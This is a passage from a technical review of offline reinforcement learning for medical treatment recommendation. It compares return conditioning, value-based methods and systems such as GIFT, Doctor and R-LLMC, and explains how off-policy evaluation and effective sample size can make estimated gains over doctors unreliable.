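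Only a total above H/2 identifies the good route, because the poor route's total can't exceed H/2. At most one course in 10^(H/2) has such a total, which is one in 10,000 with 8 decisions and one in 10 billion with 20. A doctor looking at single steps would soon notice that each right action on the good route brings twice the reward. Return conditioning misses this because it learns only from the totals of whole courses.

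The researchers then tested the idea on a simulated point moving around a plane. Each log had 100 random walks that tended to drift away from a goal in the centre. Return-conditioned models did well when the reward rose gradually towards the goal, but struggled when only the goal earned a point. In the hardest version, each step inside a ring around the goal subtracted a point, so a walk that reached the goal usually ended with a negative total. Hardly any walks had a positive total, and the return-conditioned models never learned to achieve one.

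Value-based methods also did much better on most of the standard robot logs in the study. The exception was a log of 25 human demonstrations of a robot hand turning a pen, where the Decision Transformer beat both value-based methods. The demonstrations were good but covered few situations. With 5,000 demonstrations, the value-based methods recovered. Return conditioning therefore seems to suit small logs of good decisions, if the user asks for results those decisions produced.

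### Safeguards and their costs

The most direct safeguard is to check the log before recommending a treatment. Rawat describes a rule that allows an action only if its share of past decisions is at least a set fraction of the most common action's share. In the invented clinic, where the shares were 60%, 30% and 10%, a fraction of 0.3 would allow the second drug but exclude insulin, which had the highest success rate.

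In Rawat's simulated shop, a value-based method with this rule earned 92% of the best possible return, while a simpler method without it earned 25%. But when the logged prices were almost random, the method with the rule also fell to 26%. All prices were then about equally common, so they all passed the check, no matter how few examples each had. A hospital would do better to count the patients who received each treatment as well as compare the treatments' shares.

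Counting similar patients is hard because a narrow definition of "similar" leaves few of them, while a broad one includes people whose results may not apply. A target may also be achievable even if no similar patient in the records reached it. If none of 100 did, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

A developer can also limit the target, most simply by replacing any request beyond the best result in the log with that result. Nguyen and colleagues tried this and found that no single cap suited every log. The plain network did best with a cap at 80% of the highest return for one log and at 100% for two others. A global cap also doesn't depend on the patient's state, so a user could request a newly diagnosed patient's best result for someone with advanced disease.

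At each step, Liu and colleagues estimate the best return in the log from the current state. On the nine robot logs, this raised the total score to 602, from 524 with the best of the three fixed requests. The estimate needs careful tuning, because the setting must be more extreme when good results are rarer. In a simple maze, a setting of 0.95 was enough when 10% of trips succeeded, but the researchers needed 0.99 when only 1% did. One of their two ways of estimating the best return can also produce a value that nobody achieved.

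This method would be risky for HbA1c. In a robot simulation with predictable results, the best return from a state shows what good actions can achieve. Among patients, the best result from a state may come from someone who was lucky or whose disease was milder than the record suggests. A developer could use a less extreme result, such as one that a tenth of similar patients reached, but the target would be less ambitious.

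Another method trains the network to respond sensibly to excessive requests. Nguyen and colleagues took the best 5% of logged attempts, raised their targets beyond anything in the log, and trained the model to predict the original actions. This change, combined with giving good attempts more weight in training, raised the plain network's average score from 65 to 77. On the log where it had scored −0.4, it now scored 40. However, different extreme requests tend to get similar answers. A user who asks for 5.0% and then 4.5% may see the same drugs both times, with no warning that the model is treating both as requests for the best available result.

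The system can also abstain when its uncertainty is too high, as Mao and colleagues' anaesthesia system does. But it then offers no recommendation for patients with unusual combinations of diseases, whose doctors may most want advice. Abstaining also requires a good measure of uncertainty. The model's own probabilities are a poor one, since a network can give high probabilities even when the target is rare in its training data.

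Finally, a penalty can keep recommendations close to past practice. This reduces the risk from rare drugs and unfamiliar states, but it also preserves habits such as delayed intensification. The penalty may not be enough on its own, because a series of ordinary prescriptions can produce an unusual history. *Trust Guided Decision Transformer* therefore uses only recent stretches of the history that pass a reliability test based on the log. In medicine, this could discard an old but important fact, such as a bad reaction to a drug.

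### Ambitious targets have the least evidence

*Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) points out that a requested return should be both high and present in the data, and that a value fixed in advance cannot satisfy both conditions well. To see how these conditions conflict, suppose that the next HbA1c results of 1,000 similar patients are normally distributed, with a mean of 8.0% and a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

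| Target | Patients who reached it | Largest possible increase in a drug's share | Margin of error if half of them took the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 7.5% | 266 | 3.8 times | ±6 points |
| Below 7.0% | 106 | 9.4 times | ±10 points |
| Below 6.5% | 30 | 33 times | ±18 points |
| Below 6.0% | 6 | 167 times | ±40 points |
| Below 5.5% | 1 | 1,000 times | No useful estimate |

As the target gets lower, the formula lets the recommendation differ more from past practice, but fewer patient records support it. At a target of 7.5%, the recommendation is well supported and can't differ much from what doctors already do. At 5.5%, the model would copy one patient's prescription.

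A larger log would ease these limits but not remove them. With 100,000 similar patients, about 600 would have reached 6.0%, enough for a fairly precise estimate of what they took. But the log would still have no results for a drug that nobody prescribed. According to Rawat's survey, researchers have proved that if the best policy depends on states and actions missing from the log, no method can guarantee an improvement on past practice. A hospital that wants results beyond its own records would need other evidence, such as a randomised trial or records from hospitals that prescribe differently.

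## Adding an estimate of long-term outcome

No method can learn the effect of a drug that nobody prescribed. But a log can contain the first half of a good course of treatment in one patient's record and the second half in another's. Joining the two is called stitching. Goal conditioning cannot in general stitch, because it labels each prescription with what later happened to the same patient. A system that also estimates the long-term value of each treatment can join the halves.

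### A two-visit example

In this invented example, a log covers two groups of patients who all start on one tablet. At the first visit, group 1 has an HbA1c of 9.5% and group 2 has 9.0%. The target is below 7% at the test after the second visit.

| Group | First visit | Situation at the second visit | Second visit | Patients | Reach the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add a second tablet | 8.0% on two tablets | Change nothing | 50 | 5 |
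| 1 | Start insulin | 8.0% on a tablet and insulin | Change nothing | 50 | 15 |
| 2 | Add a second tablet | 8.0% on two tablets | Add a third drug | 100 | 80 |

The best plan for group 1 would be a second tablet at the first visit and a third drug at the second. If patients at 8.0% on two tablets respond the same way regardless of their original group, 80% would reach the target. But no patient in group 1 received that combination.

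Of the 20 patients in group 1 who reached the target, 15 had started insulin. A goal-conditioned model asked for an HbA1c below 7% therefore starts insulin in 75% of group 1 and gives the other 25% a second tablet. At the second visit, it recommends a third drug for 94% of those on two tablets, because 80 of the 85 successful patients in that situation had received one. But most of group 1 are never in that situation, because the model started them on insulin. Overall, 41% would reach the target, which is twice the doctors' 20% but about half of what the log makes possible.

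A model that takes the whole history as input could do worse. It would classify a patient on two tablets as a member of group 1, where nobody received a third drug. If it therefore changed nothing at the second visit, only 25% would reach the target. Although a detailed history helps against confounding, it makes stitching harder.

Lei, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization*, describe the same failure on a small map. One logged route runs from the start through a junction to a dead end, and another runs from elsewhere through the same junction to the goal. A goal-conditioned clone at the start tends to avoid the junction, because the only logged trip from the start through the junction missed the goal. To fix this, they estimate each action's chance of reaching the goal and give the policy the highest estimate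 as an extra input.

### Working backwards from the last visit

Dynamic programming solves the two-visit problem by starting at the end. At the last visit, the value of each treatment is its success rate. At the visit before, the value of a treatment is the average value of the situations it leads to, assuming that the patient then receives the best treatment available:

Q(s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a) × max Q(s′,a′)

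The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum over the treatments a′ available there. For patients on two tablets, changing nothing has a value of 0.1 and adding a third drug 0.8, so the state has the higher of the two values, 0.8. The second tablet therefore has a value of 0.8 for group 1 at the first visit, compared with 0.3 for insulin. The calculation uses group 2's results to choose group 1's first prescription.

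Many visits and measurements produce too many states to list in a table, so researchers train a neural network to estimate Q. Temporal-difference learning repeatedly moves each estimate towards the reward at the next visit plus the estimated value of the state that followed. Later rewards usually count slightly less, because they are multiplied by a discount factor γ for each step.

The result is reliable only if the joined patients are alike. If group 2 had milder disease in a way nobody recorded, 80% would be too high for group 1, and dynamic programming would carry that error back to the first visit.

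### Why the highest estimate is often wrong

Taking the maximum also favours treatments with little evidence. Suppose the log includes another 30 patients at 8.0% on two tablets, and three of them received each of ten unusual drug combinations. If each combination works 40% of the time, there is a 48% chance that at least one worked for all three of its patients. That combination would have an estimated value of 1.0, so the program would choose it over the third drug, which worked for 80 of 100 patients. The estimated value of the first visit would then be inflated too.

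A program that learns by trial and error would try an overrated treatment and correct its estimate, but one that learns from a fixed log cannot make that correction.

Conservative Q-Learning, one of the standard methods for learning treatment from records, deliberately lowers the estimates for rare treatments. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment Stitching with Schrödinger Bridge for Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set out its loss, which has two parts:

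loss = average of [Q(s,a) − y]² + β × (average Q of comparison treatments − average Q of logged treatments)

Here y is the value that temporal-difference learning aims for. The first part fits the log. The second lowers the values of treatments the program might choose and raises those of treatments that doctors did choose, with a strength β that the developer sets. In a single state, the lowest loss is at

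Q(a) = y(a) − (β/2) × [ν(a)/μ(a) − 1]

where ν(a) is a treatment's share of the comparison treatments and μ(a) is its share of the doctors' prescriptions. With β = 0.2 and equal weight on all 12 treatments in the example, the lucky combination falls from 1.00 to 0.60 and the third drug rises from 0.80 to 0.89. The program now chooses the third drug.

However, a rare combination that truly worked every time would also be marked down to 0.60. The penalty depends on a treatment's share of prescriptions, not on the number of patients, so at the same β it would be just as large in a log a hundred times the size. The adjusted values can still rank treatments, but they are no longer success rates, so they would mislead a user who wants the expected result to match a request.

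Another approach learns only from treatments that occur in the log. It replaces the maximum with an expectile, a kind of average that gives more weight to high values. At a setting of 0.8, training penalizes an estimate that is too low four times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. In the original two-visit log, patients on two tablets would have a value of 0.72, between the plain average of 0.57 and the maximum of 0.80. That is still high enough to make the second tablet the better first prescription. Two of the three systems described below use expectiles.

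### Better targets and joined records

Some researchers have tried to get the benefit of stitching with less computation. Liu and colleagues, for example, always request the best logged return from the current state. They prove that, in theory, this does at least as well as keeping to the return of any one logged course.

However, the method would change nothing in the two-visit example. Some patients in group 1 reached the target, so the best logged result from the first visit is already a success, and most of those successes still came after insulin. The method can use a good second half only once the patient has reached the shared situation. Liu and colleagues show that looking several steps ahead removes this limit in theory.

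Their experiments suggest that value estimates still help in practice. On nine standard logs of simulated robots, their method raised a Decision Transformer's total score from 673 to 688. When they also used value estimates in training, the total reached 765. An existing method that relies on value estimates scored 808. In two medium-sized mazes with a simulated four-legged robot, the plain network scored at most 0.5 out of 100 with or without their targets.

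Shin and colleagues change the data instead. Their method, TreatStitch, works as follows:

1. It divides past treatment courses into those with high and low total scores.
2. It picks one of each and looks for a moment when the two patients were in similar states, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95.
3. It joins the start of the poor course to the end of the good one and adds the result to the training data.

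If no two states are similar enough, a second network generates a short series of intermediate states as a bridge, and further networks fill in the treatments and rewards.

They tested it with Conservative Q-Learning in EpiCare, the simulated clinic with eight versions. Remission adds 64 points to the reward, a serious adverse event subtracts 64, and the cost of treatment subtracts a small amount.

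| Training data | 131,072 courses | 1,024 courses |
|---|---|---|
| Original records only | 54.4 | 15.8 |
| With joined records | 57.9 | 35.6 |
| With joined records and bridges | 58.1 | 40.1 |
| With entirely artificial records (from a GAN) | 27.6 | 9.6 |

Joining records helped most when there were few of them, as is usual in a hospital. It did not replace real data, since the best score with 1,024 courses was well below the plain score with 131,072. Inventing whole patients made the results worse at both dataset sizes.

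The choice of endings could make a drug look more effective than it is where outcomes depend heavily on luck. If TreatStitch took endings only from patients who reached the target, the third drug would work in every joined record in the two-visit example, although it failed for 20 patients in 100. The gains in EpiCare are evidence that this did little harm there. Real patients with similar measurements may also differ in ways that nobody measured, and joining their records would hide the difference.

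### GIFT: reaching a requested measurement

GIFT (Wang et al., ICML 2026) takes a target outcome as input and chooses doses step by step. In training, it receives a penalty at every step until the patient's outcome first comes within a set distance of the target.

A narrow target makes this hard to learn, because most logged patients never reach it and their records contain only penalties. GIFT therefore relabels past courses with outcomes that the patients did reach. One network condenses the patient's history and another encodes the target. An actor-critic method then jointly trains a critic to estimate the long-term value of a dose and an actor to choose doses with high estimated value. Because the critic learns by temporal differences, it can in principle combine evidence from different patients, which relabelling alone cannot do.

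The actor may come to prefer doses that doctors seldom gave. To adjust for this, GIFT multiplies each logged reward by

ρ = π(a|s,g) / μ(a|s)

and clips the ratio to a fixed range. If the actor would choose a dose 60% of the time and doctors chose it 20% of the time, the ratio is 3. If doctors chose it only 1% of the time, the ratio would be 60, and without clipping a handful of patients could dominate training.

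Clipping makes learning more stable but biases the values. Wang and colleagues prove that training converges to a single set of values under standard assumptions, including that the log records every confounder. They also bound how far those values can be from the true ones. The bound is the error in one update multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9, an error of 0.05 could grow to 0.5, so the bound is useful only if the error in each update is small.

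The GIFT experiments used a tumour simulator and simulated outcomes based on MIMIC-III, the critical-care database. The error is the typical distance between the final outcome and the target.

| Test | GIFT | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III simulation, 6 steps | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| Tumour simulation, 3 steps | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Tumour simulation, 6 steps | 0.46 | 1.10 |

GIFT's error grew only slightly between three and six steps in the tumour simulation, while the best earlier method's grew by more than half. Part of the reason may be that GIFT responds to each new measurement. Most earlier methods predict what would happen under different sequences of treatment and then search for a fixed plan, which cannot adapt if the patient responds unexpectedly. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Counterfactual Intervention Planning to Achieve Target Outcomes*, had already tried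 to limit the errors that build up in such predictions by directly modelling the chance of reaching the target, but their planner also produces a fixed plan, and GIFT outperformed it.

Relabelling matters even when a system has a value estimate, because the critic needs examples of targets that patients reached. Without relabelling, GIFT's error rose from 0.39 to 0.95 in the MIMIC-III simulation, worse than the best earlier method, and from 0.40 to 1.53 in the tumour simulation. Replacing GIFT's clipped rewards with Conservative Q-Learning raised the errors to 0.49 and 1.04, respectively.

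The penalty stops when the patient first reaches the target, so training does not reward keeping them there. That may be acceptable for a tumour, but a user would want HbA1c to stay below 7%.

### Doctor: matching a requested total score

Pei and colleagues use a value estimate to check a goal-conditioned model's suggestions. Their system, Doctor, takes a total score for the rest of the treatment course as its target. A transformer learns to fill in hidden parts of past courses, and a second output of the same network learns to estimate the value of each treatment. At each decision, Doctor does the following:

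1. It draws several targets at random from a narrow range around the request.
2. It generates one treatment for each of them.
3. It estimates the long-term score of each treatment and chooses the one closest to the original request.
4. It subtracts the points earned and adjusts for discounting to set the target for the next decision.

Suppose a user wants six good HbA1c results out of the next eight, and Doctor generates three treatments with estimated totals of 4.1, 5.8 and 6.9. It chooses the second because 5.8 is closest to six. A system that maximised value would choose the third, which makes sense unless achieving the higher total has drawbacks that the estimate leaves out.

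Pei and colleagues prove that the chosen treatment's true value differs from the request by at most

ρ + 2ε

Here ρ is the distance between the request and the closest true value among the generated treatments, and ε is the largest error in their estimated values. If the closest treatment is worth 5.8, which is 0.2 from the request, and no estimate is wrong by more than 0.5, the chosen treatment is within 0.2 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.2 of the request. The error is doubled because the estimates can make the closest treatment seem farther from the request than it is and another treatment seem closer.

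Generating more treatments can reduce ρ but not ε. The paper shows that ρ shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number generated, provided that the treatments' values are spread continuously around the request. A choice among a few drugs does not meet that condition. The bound covers only one decision, so it does not limit how errors and chance add up over a whole course of treatment. If the request is above every estimate, Doctor picks the treatment with the highest estimate and becomes as vulnerable to overestimates as any other method that maximises value.

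Doctor's way of learning values could itself make ε large when outcomes are uncertain. It applies the expectile directly to the gap between its estimate and what happened next, and that gap is partly due to chance. For a single yes-or-no result, an expectile of 0.8 gives a treatment that works 30% of the time a value of 0.63. A user who requested 0.63 could then receive a treatment that works only 30% of the time. Pei and colleagues used an expectile of 0.8 in EpiCare, where outcomes are random.

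In one of the robot tests with the best attempts deleted, Doctor came closer to the request as the researchers raised the number of generated actions from 2 to 300. With only two, it behaved much like an ordinary return-conditioned model. They also removed parts of the system on three other logs, and measured the average distance between the requested and achieved scores:

| Version | Running robot | Hopping robot | Walking robot |
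|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 16.2 | 10.4 | 12.0 |
| Without the value check | 26.2 | 12.9 | 28.6 |
| Without random hiding during training | 32.3 | 14.5 | 24.1 |

The value check clearly helped in two of the three tasks. For the hopping robot, the difference of 2.5 is no larger than the variation between training runs.

Three simple mazes were used to test stitching because their logs contain useful parts of routes. Across the three mazes, the Decision Transformer scored a total of 78, a similar model trained to fill in hidden parts scored 89, and Doctor scored 279. Conservative Q-Learning, which estimates values without a transformer, scored 229, so most of Doctor's advantage probably comes from estimating values. Doctor matched low requests less closely. In one maze, it scored 38, 47 and 80 when asked for 10, 40 and 80 points.

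In EpiCare, changing Doctor's target also changed the score, but the score did not match the target accurately. Doubling the target from moderate to ambitious raised the score by only about 35%, and adverse events rose by about 25%.

The user also cannot set the two sides of this trade-off separately. EpiCare combines rewards for remission and penalties for adverse events into one score, so different mixtures of benefit and harm can have the same score. Its patients also change in fixed time steps. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) object in *MedGym* that such simulators cannot distinguish the same treatment given for different lengths of time, although real appointments are irregular.

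### R-LLMC: a language model proposes and a critic chooses

In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) give the value estimate a different role in their system, R-LLMC. A language model, Qwen3-4B, learns to predict which of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor levels a doctor would give a sepsis patient over the next four hours. It reads measurements labeled by name, such as heart rate and lactate. R-LLMC limits the model's output to valid dose levels, so it can calculate an exact probability for every combination.

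R-LLMC then draws eight suggested treatments from these probabilities, and a separate critic makes two estimates of each one's value. The critic was trained on past patients' survival, using the expectile method at a setting of 0.8. The program prioritizes treatments on which the two estimates roughly agree, and picks the one with the highest value among them. Another language model writes an explanation after the choice is made, so the explanation cannot affect it.

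The number of suggestions limits how far the system can depart from ordinary practice. With eight suggestions, the system can choose a treatment at most eight times as often as the language model alone would. In the original invented clinic, a critic that ranked the treatments correctly would cut the current drug's share from 60% to 2%, and raise a second drug's from 30% to 41% and insulin's from 10% to 57%. Success would rise from 23% to 45%, compared with 34% for goal conditioning.

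The researchers trained the system on 4,043 patients from MIMIC-III, kept 450 for tuning and tested it on another 500. Values run from −1 for death to +1 for survival, with a small discount for time. The table gives two estimates of each policy's value. The fitted estimate comes from a model of outcomes, and the doubly robust estimate corrects that model using reweighted results from past patients.

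| Policy | Doubly robust value | Fitted value | Effective sample, out of 500 | Ratios clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, as estimated from the log | 0.667 | 0.567 | 500 | 0% |
| R-LLMC | 0.881 | 0.685 | 1.9 | 47% |
| Same selection with a small numerical network instead of the language model | 0.880 | 0.711 | 1.5 | 48% |
| Critic alone, always choosing the highest value | 0.931 | 0.684 | 1.1 | 92% |

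R-LLMC's doubly robust value exceeds the doctors' by 0.214, with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300. R-LLMC's value is also higher in the fitted estimates, but by about 0.12.

The main estimate is so large that it is hard to believe. If we ignore the discount, a gain of 0.214 would mean about 11 more survivors per 100 patients, but only 15 in 100 patients in the test group died. Different choices of fluids and vasopressors are unlikely to prevent about seven in ten of those deaths. Pei and colleagues warn against reading the values as changes in mortality.

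The estimate also rests on an effective sample of about two patients. The interval does not include the uncertainty from retraining the models, and 47% of the ratios used to reweight past patients were clipped at a factor of 20. Results for other policies in the study show how unstable this kind of estimate can be. The language model without the critic only imitates doctors, yet its doubly robust value was −0.108, far below theirs. A version of R-LLMC that ignored disagreement between the critic's two estimates scored 1.022, although no real policy can exceed 1.

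In a second group of 571 patients at a Beijing hospital, the researchers kept the language model unchanged and retrained the critic on local data. The estimated gain over doctors was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172, so there may have been no improvement.

The bottom two rows of the table tell us more about how the system works. Replacing the language model with a small numerical network gave nearly the same result, so the estimated gain comes from the critic's selection. The language model makes the inputs and recommendations easier for clinicians to read. When the critic chose freely among all 25 treatments, the fitted value hardly changed, but almost twice as many ratios had to be clipped. The policy had moved further from what doctors did, toward decisions that the records contain little evidence to judge.

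### What a user can request

The three systems all estimate long-term outcomes, but they give the user very different kinds of control.

| System | What the user requests | What the value estimate does | Where the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT | A clinical measurement | Trains the policy to reach it | Simulated tumours and simulated critical-care outcomes |
| Doctor | A total score | Picks the treatment closest to the request | Simulated robots and a simulated clinic |
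| R-LLMC | Nothing | Picks the treatment with the highest estimated value | Records of sepsis patients |

GIFT's input is closest to what a diabetes clinician would want, because the clinician could in principle enter a target HbA1c directly. Doctor requires someone to design a score first, and a user may find it hard to decide whether a patient's target should be 40% or 80% of the best total score in the log. However, a score can combine several outcomes over a long period, such as blood sugar, side effects and cost.

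R-LLMC's developers chose survival as its aim, and users cannot change it. In sepsis this may be reasonable, since nearly every patient wants to survive. In diabetes, where a frail patient may need a looser target than a healthy one, a fixed aim would be a serious limitation. Developers could address it by training the critic with the target as an input. The language model would need no retraining, because it only proposes what doctors might prescribe. But the system could still recommend only treatments that the language model had proposed, even if a rarer one would work better for an unusually low HbA1c target.

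## Testing whether the target is reached and whether reaching it helps

Someone who asks a recommender for an HbA1c below 7% needs to know whether patients who follow its advice would get there, and whether they would be better off if they did. Researchers can test three things:

- Agreement is how often the model suggests what the doctor prescribed.
- Attainment is how often patients treated on the model's advice reach the requested target.
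- Benefit is whether those patients live longer, or with fewer complications and side effects.

Most medication recommenders have been scored only on agreement with doctors' prescriptions, and that agreement can fall as more patients reach the target. In the original invented clinic, the choices are to keep the current drug (A), add a second drug (B) or start insulin (C). The table shows how often each policy's suggestion would match the doctor's prescription, and how many patients would reach the target if each drug's success rate stayed the same.

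| Policy | Matches the doctor | Patients below 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 60% | 10% |
| Clone, drawing at random from its probabilities | 46% | 23% |
| Goal-conditioned model, drawing at random | 33% | 34% |
| Always B | 30% | 40% |
| Always C | 10% | 50% |

In the two columns, attainment falls as agreement rises because the most common prescription in this clinic is also the least successful. If doctors usually chose the best drug, agreement and attainment would rise together. A developer therefore can't use an agreement score to judge whether a model that departs from past practice has improved on it.

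### Requested and achieved results

A plot shows attainment most clearly, with the requested HbA1c on the horizontal axis and the average HbA1c that patients reach on the vertical axis. Ideally, every point lies on the diagonal, where the two are equal. A clone would produce a horizontal line, because the request doesn't affect its prescriptions. If the line runs parallel to the diagonal but above it, the recommender is still useful, since a doctor could compensate by requesting a lower value. If the line follows the diagonal and then levels off, it shows the limit of what the drugs can achieve or of what the examples in the log cover.

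The two-drug clinic shows why the plot needs many points. HbA1c there averages 6.9% on the steady drug and 7.5% on the variable one. Suppose a user requests exact values from an ideal goal-conditioned model.

| Requested HbA1c | Average HbA1c reached | Patients within half a point of the request |
|---|---|---|
| 8.0% | 7.50% | 34% |
| 7.5% | 7.50% | 38% |
| 7.0% | 6.98% | 92% |
| 6.5% | 7.50% | 25% |
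| 6.0% | 7.50% | 14% |

Testing only 7.0% and 7.5% would wrongly suggest that the model does what users ask, because for the other three targets it recommends the variable drug and misses. Even at 7.5%, where the average is exactly right, most patients end up more than half a point away, so the plot should show the spread of results as well as the average. A range such as "below 7%" has no single requested value to plot results against, so the useful measure is the share of patients who reach the range, compared with the share under usual care.

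Every target also has to be tested on the same group of patients. Some of the experiments on hospital records took each patient's target from the result the patient later reached. Patients with milder disease then get more ambitious targets, so the points would rise towards the diagonal even if the model ignored the target.

In a simulation, researchers can measure the vertical axis directly. With hospital records, they have to estimate it.

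### Importance weighting and effective sample size

Importance weighting reweights past patients by how well their treatment matches the new policy. For a course of several decisions, patient i has the weight

wᵢ = Πₜ π(aₜ|sₜ,g) / μ(aₜ|sₜ)

which multiplies one ratio for each decision t. The estimate is the weighted average Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where Gᵢ is 1 if patient i reached the target and 0 otherwise.

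Suppose 1,250 patients each have four visits, always in the same recorded state. Doctors intensify treatment at 20% of visits, and the new policy would do so at 80%. Each visit with intensification multiplies a patient's weight by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each visit without it multiplies the weight by 0.2/0.8 = 1/4.

| Visits with intensification | Patients | Weight of each patient | Share of the total weight |
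|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 1/256 | 0.2% |
| One | 512 | 1/16 | 2.6% |
| Two | 192 | 1 | 15% |
| Three | 32 | 16 | 41% |
| Four | 2 | 256 | 41% |

Two patients together have as much weight as the 32 above them in the table, and these 34 patients account for 82% of the weight in the estimate. If one of the two had missed the target instead of reaching it, the estimated success rate would have been 20 percentage points lower.

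The effective sample size measures this concentration. Sun and Tang give the usual formula:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

If all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is the number of patients. In the example, it is 385 after one visit, 118 after two, 36 after three and 11 after four. The estimate after four visits is about as uncertain as one from 11 patients who followed the new policy.

For a single decision, the effective sample size is roughly the number of patients divided by 1 + χ², where χ² is the chi-squared distance between the new policy and past practice. In the invented clinic, goal conditioning has a distance of 0.49, so 1,000 patients give an effective sample size of about 670. If each of eight decisions has the same distance, it falls to about 40. Raising the success rates to the third power brings more patients below 7%, but reduces the effective sample size to about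 370 after one decision and less than one after eight.

Researchers often alter the policy or the weights so that the estimate doesn't depend on too few patients. Sun and Tang's programs always choose one treatment in a given situation, so a single disagreement with the doctor would give a patient a weight of zero. They therefore evaluate a softened policy that follows the program 90% of the time and otherwise samples from an estimate of how doctors prescribe. They also cap the weights. These changes make the estimate more stable, but it no longer exactly describes the policy a hospital would use.

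### Estimates that use a model

Fitted Q evaluation avoids multiplying ratios. It trains a network to estimate the chance of success after each treatment, assuming that the new policy makes all the later decisions:

Q(s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a) × Σ π(a′|s′) Q(s′,a′)

This is the backward calculation from dynamic programming, except that it weights treatments by the policy's probabilities instead of choosing the best treatment. Averaging the results over patients' starting states gives the policy's estimated value.

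In the two-visit example, the plan for group 1 was a second tablet followed by a third drug, and no patient in group 1 had received both. Importance weighting within that group gives every patient a weight of zero, so it produces no estimate. Fitted Q evaluation instead uses the results of group 2 and estimates 80%, with no warning if the two groups respond differently.

A doubly robust estimate combines the two methods. For a single decision, it is the average over patients of

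model's prediction for the new policy + w × (actual result − model's prediction for the treatment received)

Suppose a model predicts that B succeeds in 35% of cases in the original clinic, where the true figure is 40%. For a policy of always choosing B, the weighted correction adds the missing 5 percentage points. With enough patients, the estimate is right if either the model's predictions or the estimated probabilities of the doctors' choices are right. But the correction uses the same weights as before, so it becomes unstable when a few patients have most of the weight.

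Researchers can also train a model of the patient and run the policy on it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, trained such a model on hospital patients for their insulin-dosing system, RL-DITR. The model's glucose predictions were off by about 38 milligrams per decilitre on average, and by about 41 on records from other hospitals. When they later tried the system on patients, average glucose fell by about 45, so the model's typical error for one reading was nearly as large as the improvement.

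Another test compared past patients by how closely their doses had matched the system's advice. Patients whose doses were close to the advice usually had good control, and average results worsened as the gap grew. This is weak evidence for the advice. If the hardest cases need unusual doses, any program that recommends ordinary doses will disagree with doctors mostly about those cases. Disagreement will then go with bad results even where the doctors were right, so a model that only imitates past prescriptions could pass the same test.

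*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses a similar comparison for a different reason. Its policies were trained to maximise different scores, but standard off-policy evaluation needs one fixed score to rank them. The study therefore relates disagreement with each policy to shared outcomes, such as the time until a patient recovers from shock. Goal-conditioned models also need a shared outcome, because meeting requests for 7% and 8% perfectly doesn't show which target is better for the patient.

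### Rankings that change with the method

Sun and Tang provide an unusually clear case of estimators disagreeing. They trained sepsis policies on records divided into steps of one, two, four or eight hours and tested them on 15% of a group of 18,377 intensive-care stays. A score of 100 means that every patient survives, and the clinicians scored 94.1. These are the results for one family of policies on records divided into two-hour steps:

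| Steps used in training | Importance weighting | Fitted Q evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 93.5 | 94.9 |
| Two hours | 93.7 | 95.8 |
| Four hours | 91.1 | 95.5 |
| Eight hours | 96.9 | 94.6 |

The eight-hour policy ranks first by importance weighting but last by fitted Q evaluation. Under importance weighting, its effective sample size was 2.2 stays and its 95% interval ran from 91.6 to 99.9, so it could be better or worse than the clinicians. Three of the four policies are worse than the clinicians by importance weighting, but all four are better by fitted Q evaluation.

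Step length in the test records also mattered. Of four policies in a second family, the one trained on four-hour steps had the highest importance-weighted score on one-hour records (97.6) and the lowest on two-hour records (91.4). Sun and Tang selected a policy separately for each test, so the two scores may belong to different versions. Shorter steps also mean more decisions per patient, which makes the weights more uneven. In Sun and Tang's validation data, the effective sample size reached more than 350 with eight-hour steps but about 80 with one-hour steps.

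A developer who picks the policy with the highest estimate may therefore be picking the one with the least reliable estimate. Sun and Tang found that estimates were close to 100 when the effective sample size was small and fell as it grew. They required a minimum effective sample size before choosing a policy, but set the minimum by hand and acknowledge that this could bias the results.

The choice of patients affects how large a survival gain a study can show. In Sun and Tang's group, 5.9% died, compared with about 9% in the log used for the Medical Decision Transformer and 15% in the R-LLMC test group, although all three came from MIMIC-III. Six more survivors per 100 patients would be a surprising gain in the R-LLMC group, but it would be impossible in Sun and Tang's because fewer than six per 100 died. Sun and Tang kept only stays long enough for all four step lengths, which they say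 may have introduced selection bias.

Leaving out incomplete records can bias the estimated value of a treatment policy. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) found that about 72% of sepsis patients in its data lacked a complete 48-hour treatment record, mostly because they left intensive care early. Reweighting the patients to account for this usually gave a higher estimate than leaving out the incomplete records, probably because patients who leave early are recovering. In a diabetes clinic, leaving out incomplete records could instead make the estimate too high, if the patients who stop coming are doing badly.

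These problems affected the AI Clinician, a famous 2018 sepsis system that appeared to choose better treatments than doctors. Singh and colleagues recount that a later analysis found the system's policy was sensitive to how the researchers had divided patients into states, and that its apparent superiority was partly an artefact of the evaluation.

### What simulators can test

A simulator lets researchers treat the same artificial patient many times with different requests. MedGym, which Wang and colleagues built from intensive-care records, combines simplified equations for the body with a neural network that corrects them. Its sepsis version follows six measurements and three treatments. It reports organ function separately from blood lactate, a warning sign, so that researchers can see a dangerous period even when the average looks good. They can also test a policy on patient models that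 weren't used to train it, and vary the time between decisions.

Testing a policy in MedGym makes it easy to find faults, such as ignoring the target or failing when appointments are irregular. But MedGym learns how patients respond from the same kind of records as the recommenders, so it can reproduce the confounding in those records and give higher scores to a policy that makes the same mistake. Each patient-specific model is also built from one patient's record, which contains only the treatments that patient received.

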